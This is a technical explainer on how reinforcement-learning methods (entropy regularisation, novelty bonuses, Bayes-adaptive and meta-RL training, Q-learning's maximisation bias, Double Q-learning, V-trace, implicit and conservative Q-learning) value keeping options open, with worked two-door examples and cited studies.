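The coefficient α weights entropy relative to reward. If a state has K equally good actions, each worth Q, the best policy chooses evenly among them and the state is worth Q + α log K. An agent trained this way therefore learns values that include a bonus for having many actions available.

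This value differs from the option value defined earlier, which was the gain from choosing after learning something. Suppose that waiting leads to a room with eight doors that all give exactly 0.5. The choice of door makes no difference, so the option value is zero. With α = 0.05, however, SAC's entropy bonus counts the identical doors as separate actions, so its critic values the room at 0.5 + 0.05 · log 8 ≈ 0.604 and ranks it above committing.

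The effect builds up because the agent collects the entropy bonus at every step. With γ = 0.99 and four equally good actions at each step, staying in the environment indefinitely is worth 100 · 0.05 · log 4 ≈ 6.9 in entropy alone, while ending the episode adds nothing. Of the methods in the table, SAC most directly raises the critic's values for states that keep many actions open, whatever the task rewards.

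SAC also handles the dangerous door better than ε-greedy does. Its best policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α), so the probability of an action falls steeply as its Q-value drops. If α is about 0.34, the agent opens the unlit door 5% of the time, as the ε-greedy agent did, but it opens the door with the penalty of 13 less than once in 10¹⁷ visits. It first has to learn how bad that door is, which may mean opening it. An extra action also doesn't always raise the value of a room for an unskilled agent. If the agent picks doors at random, adding a third door with no reward raises the room's value only if α is above about 0.41.

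In PPO's usual form the entropy is a separate term in the loss, with its own coefficient c, next to the actor's objective and the critic's squared error. It makes the actor's choices more even in the states it visits. The critic still trains on the λ-return, which contains only rewards and value estimates. A room with eight identical doors is therefore worth the same to PPO's critic as a room with one. (A developer who added the entropy to the reward at each step would get SAC's effect instead.)

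The entropy term does keep the agent trying avoided options, up to a point. Balancing its gradient against ∂J/∂a shows that, for a fixed q, training settles at log-odds of

a = (q − 0.6)/c

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the agent still waits in about 12% of episodes. With c = 0.01, a common setting, it waits in fewer than one in 20,000. A larger coefficient has a drawback, though. Mei and colleagues note that with exact gradients, entropy regularisation speeds up convergence, but it converges to the policy that is best with the entropy term included, which differs from the one that earns the most reward.

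*Novelty bonuses* reward the agent for reaching states or taking actions that it has rarely tried. A simple version adds β/√n to the reward, where n is the number of tries so far. Suppose that β = 1, that q is 0.5, and that the agent has already committed thousands of times, so committing has almost no bonus left. The bonus for waiting exceeds its 0.1 disadvantage for about 100 tries, which give the agent the practice it needs. If it learns to use the light in that time, waiting will be the better choice even without a bonus. If it doesn't, the bonus shrinks below 0.1 and the agent goes back to committing.

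Because the exploration bonus is part of the reward, the critic passes it back to earlier states, and for a while a route to unfamiliar places looks valuable. But the bonus depends on how unfamiliar a place is, not on how many options it offers, so an unfamiliar dead end earns more than a familiar room with ten useful doors. An agent may also explore to learn something that will improve its later choices, but a count of past tries doesn't measure that benefit.

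*Optimistic starting values* have a similar effect without changing the reward. The developer sets every stored value higher than any real return, so an action's returns fall short of its stored value until the agent has tried it enough. Suppose a Sarsa agent always takes the action with the highest stored value, all its values start at 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. It stores one value for the lit door and one for the unlit door. The lit door's value falls towards 1 but never below it, while the unlit door's value drops below 1 after seven tries, so the agent opens the unlit door at most seven times. Commit's value drops below 1 after twelve tries, while Wait's value stays above 1, so the agent commits at most twelve times and from then on always waits and opens the lit door.

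An agent that starts with all its values at 0 and commits first may never wait, because Commit's value rises above 0 while Wait's stays there. An optimistic agent differs only in what it assumes about actions it hasn't tried. Its first estimate for waiting is 2 whether the room has two doors, fifty doors or no exit. This high estimate lasts longer with fifty untried doors, because the agent lowers its estimate for each door only after trying it. The high estimate disappears once the agent knows all the doors, and the stored value then reflects only the return from the door the agent actually opens.

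## How does uncertainty change the value of an open option?

An agent may know exactly how its environment works but not how the next chance event will turn out, or it may not know which of several possible environments it is in. Either kind of uncertainty can make an open option valuable, provided that the agent learns something before it has to choose and then acts on it. The agent can often learn the outcome of a chance event by waiting, but it usually has to try things to find out which environment it is in, and this uses up time or reward.

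### Waiting for news

Economists worked out the value of waiting to make an irreversible decision in the 1970s. The founding papers are *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model, in which someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it alone and decide later.

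Suppose a city can build a road through a forest this year, which brings a benefit of 1 this year and 5 next year. If it leaves the forest standing, it gets nothing this year but learns whether the forest is worth 8 or 0 to its residents. The two values are equally likely. Next year, it can keep the forest if it is worth 8, or build the road for a benefit of 5 if the forest is worth 0. Building now is worth 6, and waiting is worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, so the city should wait.

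A planner who replaces the forest's uncertain value with its average, 4, reaches the opposite decision and builds now. If the forest were worth exactly 4, the city would build next year anyway, for a payoff of 5, so building now, for a payoff of 6, would be better. Henry proved that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often, even when the decision maker is indifferent to risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Fisher admits that "generations of benefit/cost analysts", himself included, used the shortcut.

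The *quasi-option value* of leaving the forest is 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, which is again an expected maximum minus a maximum expectation. Arrow and Fisher chose the name to distinguish it from an older notion of option value that depended on risk aversion. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the matching rule that firms should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. For the city, deferring costs 1 and the information is worth 1.5, so the rule favors waiting.

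The *value of information* for a whole decision is how much the best plan improves when the agent can have the information before it chooses. It can be smaller than the quasi-option value. In the two-door example, the light adds 0.5 to the value of the room but only 0.4 to the value of the best plan at the start, because without the light the agent would commit and earn 0.6 instead of entering the room. For the city, the chance to learn raises the value of the best plan from 6 to 6.5, a gain of 0.5, while the quasi-option value is 1.5. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the two quantities are distinct.

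Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that quasi-option value is the value of learning given that the forest is still there, while the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment is the net value of preserving it. Dixit and Pindyck's measure is what a firm gains from being able to postpone a project. Fisher argues that the two values are formally the same, but his algebra cancels terms that are equal only if waiting is the better choice even without any news, and for the city it isn't.

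All these results assume that the decision maker acts on new information. Suppose the city's officials do so with probability k and otherwise build the road whatever they have learned. Leaving the forest is then worth 5 + 1.5k, which is more than 6 only if k is above 2/3. A critic trained on the city's own record would estimate the value as 5 + 1.5k.

Poor information has the same effect as poor use of it. If the light in the room is right with probability p and the agent follows it with probability f, the agent opens the right door with probability

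q = f · p + (1 − f)(1 − p)

When p and f are both 0.7, q is 0.58 and the agent should commit. If either p or f were 1, q would be 0.7 and the agent should wait.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that learning favours the reversible choice in more cases than economists had thought, but not when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning that they are reluctant to accept less now for more later. This exception doesn't apply to an agent that maximises a plain sum of rewards.

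### Two tries at the same doors

Suppose the room has no light, so the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and it gets two tries. The same door gives a reward of 1 on both tries, but the agent doesn't know which door it is. On each try, it can instead commit for a reward of 0.6.

| Agent | What it does | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the door | Opens it twice | 2.0 |
| Remembers its first try | Opens either door, then the one that pays | 1.5 |
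| Has no memory | Commits twice | 1.2 |
| Has no memory | Opens a door at random twice | 1.0 |

An agent that remembers its first try should open a door, even though this earns 0.1 less on that try than committing does. Whatever it finds, it then knows which door gives the reward, so it earns 1 instead of 0.6 on the second try.

The optimal value for a known world, 2.0, is more than this agent can expect to collect, and relying on it can lead to a bad decision. If Commit paid 0.8, committing twice would earn 1.6 and exploring would still earn 1.5, but an agent that relied on the value of 2.0 would explore anyway. The value of a memoryless policy understates the worth of exploring because it leaves out what the first try could teach. With the original Commit payoff, opening a door is worth 1.0 under that policy, less than the 1.2 from committing.

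The value of finding out grows with the time left to use the answer. With n tries and a Commit reward of c, exploring first earns 0.5 + (n − 1) and always committing earns nc, so the agent should explore if

c < 1 − 1/(2n)

The limit is 0.5 for one try, 0.75 for two and 0.95 for ten. On the last try, information has no value at all.

### The Bayes-adaptive decision process

The value of 1.5 is an optimal value too, but in a different decision problem, one whose states include what the agent believes. Let b be the agent's belief, a probability for each world M that it might be in. After each step the agent updates b by Bayes' rule to a new belief b′. The pair (s, b) then has all the properties of an ordinary state, and the result is a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process:

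V*(s,b) = max_a E[ r + γV*(s′,b′) ]

The expectation draws a world from b, and then the reward r and next state s′ from that world. In the two-try problem, γ is 1 and the calculation runs backwards from the last try:

- With one try left and no idea which door pays, the value is max(0.6, 0.5) = 0.6.
- With one try left and the paying door known, the value is 1.
- With two tries left and no idea, committing is worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and opening a door is worth 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

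The value of information enters the equation through b′. Unlike the novelty bonuses of the previous section, the equation doesn't reward exploring for its own sake. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) write in *VariBAD* that the best policy reduces its uncertainty "only insofar as it helps to maximise the expected return". They also note that this return can't exceed that of an agent that already knows its environment. In the example, the informed agent's expected return is 2.0 and the best policy's is 1.5, so the value of being told the right door in advance is 0.5.

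POWER, like the 2.0, assumes that the agent knows its reward function from the start. An agent that has to discover its rewards by visiting places would get less on average, and in an environment with one-way doors it could lose a lot by choosing a side before it had seen both.

Because the Bayes-adaptive process is a Markov decision process, an extra action can never lower its optimal value. But it can be solved only for the smallest problems, because the number of possible beliefs is enormous. A common shortcut is *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one world from its belief, acts for a while as if that world were the real one, and then updates. This gives the right answer for the two doors with Commit at 0.6. But with only one try, posterior sampling would still open a door and earn 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from Commit, because some door has a reward of 1 in every world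 it could draw.

### How an agent can learn these values from its own returns

An agent can also learn to act well under uncertainty without computing a belief. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, developers train one agent on many related tasks so that it learns to adapt to new ones. Each training run consists of two tries in the same randomly chosen world. The agent's network has a memory and receives the agent's past actions and rewards as input. The return is the sum of the rewards from both tries.

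Write h for the history so far. A critic that receives h learns the average of the returns that followed it, which equals

V^π(h) = Σ_M p(M|h) · V^π_M(h)

where V^π_M(h) is what the agent goes on to earn in world M. Training never calculates the probabilities p(M|h). Each world simply turns up in the average as often as it produces that history. If the agent opened the left door and earned 1, every episode with that history comes from a world where the left door pays. An ordinary on-policy critic can therefore learn a value that reflects the agent's uncertainty, but only if it has the history.

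Suppose the actor remembers its first try and uses it perfectly, but the critic receives only the try number, so it gives the second try the same value whatever happened on the first. With λ = 0, the first action gets credit for later rewards only through that estimate, so opening a door scores 0.1 worse than committing and training discourages it. With λ = 1, the actual reward of the second try counts, and opening a door scores 0.3 better than committing (1.5 against 1.2).

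The agent still has to learn how to use what it finds. If it opens the right door on the second try with probability u, opening a door first is worth 0.5 + u, which beats the 1.2 from committing only when u is above 0.7. An untrained agent has u = 0.5, so training at first pushes it towards committing, as in the original two-door example. The threshold falls with more tries. With n tries, u must be above 0.6 + 0.1/(n − 1), which is 0.61 for eleven tries.

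A developer can also remove the incentive to explore by training on each try separately. If the return gives the second try a weight of g, then even for an agent with perfect memory, exploring gives a higher return only when 0.5 + g is more than 0.6 + 0.6g, that is, when g is above 0.25. Standard training on single episodes sets g to zero.

### Small tasks with known answers

This kind of training maximises the average return over random worlds, which is also what a Bayes-adaptive agent maximises if its starting belief is the mix of training tasks. A perfectly trained agent with enough memory should therefore behave Bayes-optimally. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this prediction in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), using tasks where they could calculate the optimal behaviour exactly.

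Four of their fourteen tasks were bandits with two arms and 20 pulls. In one of them, each arm's chance of paying was a new uniform random draw in every episode. An agent that knew the better arm would earn 2/3 per pull on average, and one that pulled at random 1/2. They trained recurrent networks on returns alone, with an actor-critic method, for 100 million steps, and compared them with the exact solution over 500 episodes. Across ten training runs, the rewards of the trained agents were virtually the same as those of the optimal one. (The other ten tasks were prediction problems without actions, with a similar result.)

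Mikulik and colleagues also found that the networks' internal states could be mapped closely onto the running counts that an optimal agent keeps. When they replaced the recurrent memory with a window over the last few steps, short windows severely damaged performance. They caution that their results depend on the network being able to represent the optimal policy and on training reaching it, and either condition may fail on harder tasks. They compared behaviour and internal states and did not measure the critic directly.

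*VariBAD* studies a somewhat larger problem, in which an agent searches a five-by-five grid for a hidden goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 on the goal and −0.1 elsewhere, and it returns to the start every 15 steps while the goal stays in the same place. One network compresses the history into an approximate belief and learns by predicting past and future states and rewards. The policy receives that belief and trains on-policy, using only recent data.

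Even the Bayes-optimal agent has to search for the goal, so it earns less in the first episode than an agent that knows where the goal is, but it catches up in the second. VariBAD, averaged over 20 training runs, caught up in the third episode, and posterior sampling needed six. Posterior sampling repeatedly picks one possible goal and walks straight to it, so it crosses squares it has already searched.

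Zintgraf and colleagues then tested the methods on four simulated-robot problems. In two, the robot had to run either forwards or backwards and could learn which only from the reward. Only VariBAD and RL², a simpler recurrent method, adapted within the first episode, where they performed nearly as well as a policy that was given the true task description. The other methods needed more episodes, but they weren't designed to do well in the first.

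### Language models

A language model's context gives it a memory of the text it has already read and written, but that alone doesn't make it explore. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) gave models simple bandit problems in their prompts and found that in most set-ups they often stopped trying the best arm and never returned to it. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately. Every model did worse than a simple linear regression at choosing the best action from past data, but the models were useful for suggesting candidates when there were very many actions. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

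*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LaMer, a method that trains directly for exploration. LaMer gives Qwen3-4B up to three tries at a task from the same starting position. After a failure, the model writes a reflection that it can read on the next try. Early actions get credit for success on later tries, multiplied by 0.6 for each try in between. The paper compares LaMer with ordinary training on the same number of attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one try and within three.

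| Task | Best ordinary training, 1 try → 3 tries | LaMer, 1 try → 3 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 41.6 → 44.1 | 42.4 → 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 74.4 |
| Webshop (online shopping) | 73.4 → 75.2 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

MineSweeper is the closest match to the two-try doors, because a failed attempt shows where a mine is. The LaMer model did 8 points worse on the first try and 19 points better by the third. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so the model's gain there can't come from uncovering hidden facts. More likely, the model got better at correcting its own plans.

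The best discount also varied by task: 0.9 beat 0.6 in MineSweeper, while 0.6 was best in the other two. With a weight of 0.6 on the second try, exploring would be worthwhile for an agent at the two doors only if u were above about 0.77. LaMer's default training algorithm uses no critic, so credit for exploring came directly from realised returns. Training took about twice as long as ordinary training because the tries have to run one after another.

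*MAGE* (2026) applies a similar scheme to games against other agents. It rewards the model for the final episode of a series, so poor results in earlier episodes don't lower its reward. With two doors, the agent should then open a door first even if Commit gave a reward of 0.99. This is the right incentive if early mistakes do no harm in use, but otherwise it makes the agent explore too much.

Exploration can also happen within one response, when a model tries an approach, drops it and tries another. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning on a known task gives no incentive for this, since the best policy goes straight to the right answer. In its contrasting example, four answers are equally likely. A policy that can't respond to feedback succeeds at most a quarter of the time, while one that tries the answers in turn always succeeds.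 This comparison assumes the agent finds out whether each attempt was right. A model working on a mathematics problem gets no such signal, so it has to judge from its own text whether an approach is failing.

The training method BARL scores each reasoning step by its average value over several candidate answers, weighted by how plausible each still is. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, BARL beat GRPO by 0.4 to 1.9 points on three models, and beat a stronger baseline by 0.6 or 0.7. These gains are small, and Zhang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best test average for every method. BARL also used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO on the same problems.

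### Why varied tasks make options pay

These agents learned to keep possibilities open because doing so raised the returns they actually received. A single fixed task can't produce that effect once the agent has learned the task. Suppose the agent must choose between a corridor with one red door and a hall with a red, a green and a blue door. In each episode only one colour gives a reward of 1, and the agent finds out which one after choosing where to go.

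If the rewarded colour is red in every training episode, the corridor is worth 1 and the hall is worth q, the chance that the agent opens the right door there. The green and blue doors can only lead to mistakes. If each of the three colours is rewarded equally often, the corridor is worth 1/3 and the hall is still worth q. An on-policy critic then gives the hall the higher value once q exceeds 1/3, because it averages over episodes in which the agent used different doors.

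When the agent chooses, the critic's estimate is the average of what this agent earns in each training task. This is essentially the suboptimal POWER that Turner and colleagues defined, with the training tasks as the distribution over reward functions. Training on varied tasks gives the critic this average, which training on one reward function did not, but only over the tasks included in training.

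The order of events matters as much as the variety of tasks. If the agent learns the colour before choosing, it has no reason to prefer the hall when the colour is red. Varied training then teaches it to go where each task requires, and it gains nothing from staying flexible.

Rare tasks add little to the value of keeping options open. If green and blue are each rewarded in 1% of episodes, the corridor has a value of 0.98, so an agent that makes a mistake in 3% of its visits to the hall should choose the corridor. Because these tasks are rare, the agent also gets little practice with the green and blue doors, which makes mistakes there more likely.

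There must also be more variety than the agent can memorise. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO for several passes over the same problems and limited its answers to 32 tokens. The model learned to skip the reasoning and write only the final answer. It matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens but did poorly on new problems. Once a model has memorised the answers, it has no uncertainty about which world it is in, so gathering information doesn't increase its training returns.

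Even a perfectly trained agent values information according to the mix of tasks it trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that such agents are neutral about ambiguity, meaning that they act in an unfamiliar situation as if they knew the odds. Suppose the door with the reward always stays the same for both tries in training, but is redrawn before each try in use. The agent will still open a door on its first try and rely on the result for its second, for a total of 1.0, while committing twice would give 1.2. Exploring would be better only if the door stayed the same in more than 40% of tasks and was redrawn in the rest.

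## Does off-policy learning supply the missing option value?

Off-policy learning can supply the missing value, but only for options that appear in the data. Q-learning, the best-known method, also assigns states option value they don't have. How much value a method assigns to an option depends on which policy's value it estimates. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy, while most other off-policy methods estimate the value of a policy closer to the one that produced the data.

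### Credit without practice

Even for an agent that opens doors at random (q = 0.5), Q-learning comes to value waiting at 1, as the first section showed, and opening the lit door once by luck can be enough. Both doors give fixed rewards once the light is on, so the learning rate can be 1, which means that each update replaces the stored value. All values start at 0. The first time the agent happens to open the lit door, it stores Q(room, lit) = 1. The next time it waits, the update for waiting uses

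max( Q(room, lit), Q(room, unlit) ) = max(1, 0) = 1

so Q(start, Wait) becomes 1, although the agent still opens the wrong door half the time.

Off-policy learning differs more from on-policy learning when an option takes several steps to use. With five rooms in a row, the random agent's on-policy value for waiting is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, and on-policy values favour waiting only once q passes 0.90. Q-learning needs one episode in which the agent gets through all five rooms, which a random agent does in one of every 32 waiting episodes on average. If the agent stores the steps of that episode and trains on them again from last to first (a form of *experience replay*), Q(start, Wait) rises to 1 without another visit.

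The accuracy of this credit depends on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that always takes the action with the highest stored value will open the lit door, so its behaviour soon matches the estimate. The estimate stays too high if the agent keeps exploring, as in cliff walking, or if a separate actor learns slowly. An agent that used Q-learning's values at the start but kept opening doors at random would wait and earn 0.5, when committing would have earned it 0.6.

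### Options missing from the data

If the agent has never opened the lit door, Q(room, lit) keeps its starting value, whatever is behind the door. With a neural network, the estimate for an untried action instead depends on how the network generalises from the actions in the data. The maximum takes the highest estimate, whether or not it is accurate.

An agent that is still collecting data can correct an overestimate, because the high value leads it to try the action. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't test its estimates this way. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes how the errors then accumulate. Training adjusts the Q-function only on actions in the dataset, but the update targets use actions that the new policy would choose. Training also pushes that policy towards high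 Q-values, so the policy drifts towards actions whose values are overestimated.

For example, suppose the room has a third door that nobody opened in the data, and the network estimates that it gives 1.3. Q-learning then values the room at 1.3, and the trained agent waits and opens the third door every time. If the door actually gives 0, the agent earns 0 on every visit, and nothing in the dataset can correct the estimate.

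### Noise that looks like option value

The maximum also causes errors when the agent has tried every action. If a state has ten actions whose rewards are normally distributed around −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, no agent can average more than −0.1 there. After one try of each action, however, the highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so Q-learning values the state at about 1.44.

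This is the option-value formula, an expected maximum minus a maximum expectation, applied to the wrong quantity. An agent that could see the ten rewards before choosing would earn 1.44 on average, and the state would have an option value of 1.54. Q-learning values the state as if the agent could do this, but here the agent sees only the rewards of past tries, which don't predict the next ones.

Averaging over n tries shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so the highest estimate averages 1.54/√n − 0.1:

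| Tries of each action | Average of the highest estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.67 | −0.1 |
| 16 | 0.28 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| 237 | 0.00 | −0.1 |

If the alternative is to stop and earn 0, the estimates favour the worthless state, on average, until the agent has tried each action about 237 times, or 2,370 tries in all. If the alternative is instead Commit, worth 0.6, and waiting leads to ten unlit doors that each give 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the gap is again 0.1. But these rewards have a standard deviation of only 0.5, so the estimates stop favouring the doors, on average, after about 59 tries of each.

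The error also grows with the number of actions. On average, the highest of two such estimates is too high by 0.56, the highest of ten by 1.54, and the highest of a hundred by 2.51. Q-learning can therefore make an agent keep options open even when they are useless, especially when there are many options and the agent has tried each only a few times.

Sutton and Barto call this *maximisation bias* and demonstrate it in a small experiment. From the first state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and variance 1, so going left is always a mistake. The Q-learning agent chose at random a tenth of the time, so it had to go left in at least 5% of episodes. Averaged over 10,000 runs, it at first went left much more often than right. Even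 after the rate levelled off, it went left about 5 percentage points more often than exploration required.

The bias persisted in that experiment partly because the learning rate stayed at 0.1. At that rate, a stored value is as noisy as an average of the last 19 tries, however long training lasts. If the agent tried ten such actions equally often, the highest estimate would stay at about 0.25. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (2020) tested a variant of the problem and found that the bias was strong after few episodes and seemed to disappear with more.

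*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that the bias can arise without random rewards. If a state has m actions that are all worth the same, and the estimates are correct on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), whatever caused the errors. With ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least 0.33.

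They also studied DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games, which are deterministic. They compared its value estimates with the discounted rewards that its best learned policy collected. In the six games they show, the estimates ended up well above the true values. In two of those games the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began.

A uniform overestimate would do no harm, because it wouldn't change which action looks best. But the errors differ between states, and because each update uses the next state's estimate, they spread to the states that lead there. Van Hasselt and his co-authors distinguish this from the optimistic starting values described earlier, which lead an agent to try untried actions. Maximisation bias arises only after the agent has updated its estimates, when they appear certain.

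### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The bias arises because Q-learning uses the same noisy numbers to pick the best action and to say how good it is. Hado van Hasselt's remedy, which he published in 2010 in *Double Q-learning*, is to keep two tables and train each on a different part of the experience. One picks the action and the other gives its value:

Q₁(s,a) ← Q₁(s,a) + η · ( r + γ Q₂(s′, b*) − Q₁(s,a) ), where b* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′,b)

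On other steps the two tables swap roles. In the state with ten worthless actions, Q₁ is used to choose the action that happened to get the best rewards in its own data. Q₂ is updated from different tries, so its estimate for that action averages −0.1, the correct value. In Sutton and Barto's experiment, the bias had essentially no effect on Double Q-learning.

Double Q-learning can also underestimate. Suppose the reward behind each of the two doors has added noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each table has one try of each door. The true value of the room is still 1, but ordinary Q-learning estimates it at 1.20 on average. Q₁ ranks the lit door higher only 76% of the time, so Double Q-learning's estimate averages 0.76, which is also what an agent that chose its door by Q₁ would earn on average. In this case, Double Q-learning's average estimate is the on-policy value of an agent that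 acts on what it has learned so far, and that value rises towards 1 as the agent learns more.

*Double DQN*, the neural-network version, uses the current network to pick the action and an older copy to estimate that action's value. Its estimates on the Atari games were much closer to the true values, and it scored much higher on several of the games. The older copy isn't independent of the current network, though, and according to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), Double DQN only partly removes the bias.

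### V-trace: a value between two policies

Many off-policy methods estimate the value of the agent's current policy from data that an older policy produced, without taking a maximum. This corrects the lag of an ordinary critic. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) needs this correction because it collects experience on many machines at once, and the policy on those machines is usually several updates behind the one in training.

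The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which weights each action by π(a|s)/μ(a|s), the ratio of its probabilities under the target policy π and the behaviour policy μ. If the old policy opened the lit door half the time and the new one opens it 90% of the time, each lit door in the data gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each unlit door gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted estimates are correct on average, but the weights can be huge when an action was rare in the data, and they multiply over many steps, which makes the estimates very noisy.

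Espeholt and colleagues' method, *V-trace*, therefore caps the weights at a level ρ̄, usually 1. For the room, the estimate stops moving when the weighted errors cancel:

0.5 · 1 · (1 − V) + 0.5 · 0.2 · (0 − V) = 0

This gives V = 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833, which is between the old policy's 0.5 and the new policy's 0.9. In general, V-trace converges to the value of a policy that takes each action with a probability proportional to

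min( ρ̄ · μ(a|s), π(a|s) )

With ρ̄ = 1.5, the room's value is 0.882. At 1.8 or above, the cap has no effect and the value is 0.9. As ρ̄ approaches 0, the value falls towards 0.5, its value under the old policy. V-trace also caps a second set of weights, which determine how much a later error affects earlier states, but that cap changes only how fast the estimate converges.

This partial correction can change a decision. In the earlier example of a lagging critic, q had risen from 0.5 to 0.7 while the critic's estimate for the room was still 0.5. With the old policy's data and a cap of 1, V-trace converges to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which correctly ranks waiting above committing.

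But if the policies are very different, the cap removes most of the correction. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) considers two policies that mirror each other. If the old policy opened the lit door 10% of the time and the new one opens it 90% of the time, the smaller of the two policies' probabilities is 0.1 for each door, and V-trace values the room at 0.5 however much data it has. The critic therefore still favours committing, even though the agent has learned to use the light.

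Schmitt and colleagues trained agents on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D environments, and found that learning only from stored experience failed. Using new experience for one-eighth of the data was enough to make training stable, and the agents then needed less new experience than purely on-policy ones.

Importance weights correct for how often the old policy took each action, but not for how often it visited each state. In *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zahavy and colleagues (2021) reweighted the updates to account for state visits and raised their agent's median score on 57 Atari games from 403% to 497% of the human level. Without such a correction, learning can diverge when a neural network trains off-policy on its own value estimates, a combination called the "deadly triad".

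None of these corrections adds value for an option that neither the old nor the new policy uses. If both policies always open the unlit door, V-trace gives the room a value of 0, although its optimal value is 1.

### Implicit Q-learning: a dial between average and maximum

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, move a state's estimated value from the average towards the maximum without estimating the value of any action that isn't in the data. Their critic minimises a weighted squared error. The weight is τ when an action in the data is worth more than the state's estimate, and 1 − τ when it is worth less. With τ = 0.5 the weights are equal, so the estimate is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best action in the data. This estimate is called the τ-*expectile*.

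In the two-door room, the lit door is worth 1 and the unlit door 0. If the data contain the lit door in a share q of visits, the estimate m settles where the two sides balance:

τ · q · (1 − m) = (1 − τ)(1 − q) · m

With q = 0.5 this gives m = τ, so the choice of τ directly sets the room's value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses τ = 0.7 in its sample code, which would give the room a value of 0.7 and favour waiting. For other values of q, the odds of m are the odds of τ times the odds of q, so τ must be closer to 1 if the agent rarely opens the lit door. With q = 0.1, even τ = 0.9 gives only m = 0.5.

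At the same τ, an option that takes several steps gets a lower estimate. With five rooms in a row and q = 0.5, the estimate for waiting is τ⁵. At τ = 0.9 that is 0.59, slightly too low to beat committing, while an ordinary average of the data's returns would be only 0.03. Kostrikov and colleagues found a similar contrast in Ant Maze, a set of simulated maze tasks in which an agent must combine parts of several unsuccessful or inefficient routes. Methods that estimate the value of the data's policy and then improve that policy once did very poorly, and implicit Q-learning did much better.

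A lopsided error could overvalue a state because of lucky outcomes. If the room had no light, opening a door would still give 1 half the time, and a critic that favoured the higher outcomes would value the room at τ instead of 0.5. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this by training two functions. The Q-function uses an ordinary squared error, so it averages over chance and gives each unlit door 0.5. The state's value is the expectile of these Q-values over actions, which is also 0.5 because both doors are worth the same. The room's value therefore rises above the average over actions only if some action in the data was better than another.

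A separate step trains the final policy to imitate the data, weighting actions in proportion to exp(β · (Q − V)) so that better ones count more. With q = 0.5, the agent opens the lit door about 95% of the time if β = 3 and 73% if β = 1, regardless of τ. With τ = 0.9 and β = 1, the critic's value for the room would be 0.9, but the agent would earn 0.73 there on average.

### Pessimistic methods

Other offline methods deliberately lower the values of actions that are rare in the data. Kumar and colleagues' *conservative Q-learning*, or CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training error. The penalty pushes down the values of actions that the new policy would choose and pushes up those of actions in the data. With a separate stored value for each action and exact updates, the result is

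Q(s,a) = usual target − α · ( π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1 )

α sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose α = 0.1, the new policy opens the lit door 90% of the time, and that door was opened in half the visits in the data. The lit door's value falls from 1 to 0.92 and the unlit door's rises from 0 to 0.08, so the room is worth about 0.84 to the new policy instead of 0.9. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this reduction is given by the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how much the new policy differs from the one that produced the data. It is zero if the two policies are the same.

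The reduction grows quickly as the option becomes rarer in the data. The table gives the room's value for three datasets. V-trace and CQL evaluate a policy that opens the lit door 90% of the time.

| Method | Lit door in 50% of visits | Lit door in 10% | Lit door never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the data's returns | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| V-trace, cap 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, τ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
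| CQL, α = 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.19 | Falls without limit |
| Q-learning | 1 | 1 | Depends on a guess |

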